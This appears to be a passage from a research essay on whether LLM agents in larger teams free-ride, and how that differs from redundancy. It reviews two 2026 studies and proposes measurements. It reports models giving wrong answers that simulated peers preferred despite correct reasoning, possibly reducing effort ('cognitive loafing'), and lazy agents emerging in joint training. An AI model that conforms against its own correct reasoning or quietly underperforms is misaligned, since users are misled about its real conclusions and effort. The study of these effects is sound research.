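Agents in larger teams often seem to contribute less, as they would if they were free-riding. In the hidden-profile tasks, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by only 1 point in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, with gains of 6 points in groups of five and 20 in groups of six. Groups of five or more also did different tasks from smaller groups, and there were only five tasks for each size.

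As in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, larger groups can fail more often even if no agent makes less effort, because every member has to do its part. If each agent independently has an 80% chance of mentioning its unique fact, the chance that all the facts are shared is 51% in a group of three and 21% in a group of seven.

Redundancy can produce a similar pattern. Over a century ago, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that people pulling a rope together pulled less per person than they did alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply his name to teams of up to 30 agents that answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They do not measure how hard each agent works. They ask how many independent agents would provide as much evidence as the team, using a standard formula for samples whose members resemble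 one another:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B had a $\rho$ of about 0.97 before they communicated. At that level, thirty agents are equivalent to $30/(1+29\times0.97)$, or about 1.03, independent ones. The agents could not have been leaving the work to others, because each had answered alone.

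Communication can add to the redundancy. On arithmetic problems with open-ended answers, a team of thirty agents had the diversity of about six independent answers when agents reread only their own work, and of 1.8 when they read one another's. But after reading other agents' answers, more agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one than from a right answer to a wrong one, so the drop in diversity is not evidence that they worked less.

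Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a placebo in which agents read answers to unrelated questions. In the placebo, agents improved on the arithmetic problems about as much as when they reread their own work, and seeing other agents' real answers added little further improvement. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion therefore came from having another attempt. Of the changes the researchers tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on how much independent evidence a team could provide.

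An operator could easily mistake this redundancy for under-sharing, because the thirtieth agent adds almost nothing. To tell them apart, we would run the same agent alone and in teams of different sizes, and record its accuracy, number of steps and agreement with the others. An agent that reduces its effort should take fewer steps or be less accurate individually in larger teams. With redundancy alone, steps and individual accuracy would not change with team size, but agreement would be high. An idle partner, like the lazy agents that emerged in joint training, would also stand out in this record because it would take few steps.

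In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) claim to find reduced effort, which they call cognitive loafing. They gave three models tasks from three benchmarks, along with a description of up to five other AI models that agreed on a wrong answer. These other models were simulated, so the tested model had no teammate to leave work to.

With two simulated peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and from 100% to 23% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also fell, but by less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing with any number of peers.

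Shehata and Li define loafing as making less effort than a task requires, but they infer it mainly from the accuracy of the final answer. They assume that social pressure lowers accuracy, and they do not compare how much work a model does with and without peers. Their own examination of the models' reasoning suggests conformity instead, which can happen even when a model has done all the work. In one comparison with two peers, the reasoning scored 0.68 for validity, while the final answers scored 0.23 for accuracy. In many cases, the model must have worked out the right answer and then given the wrong one that its supposed peers preferred.

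Some of the other failures could still involve reduced effort, since the models sometimes did not engage with the task at all. To test this directly, researchers could tell a model that teammates are working on the same problem, show it none of their answers, and count its tool calls and reasoning steps. Because the model would have no answer to copy, a drop in those counts would be much better evidence that it was relying on others to do the work.
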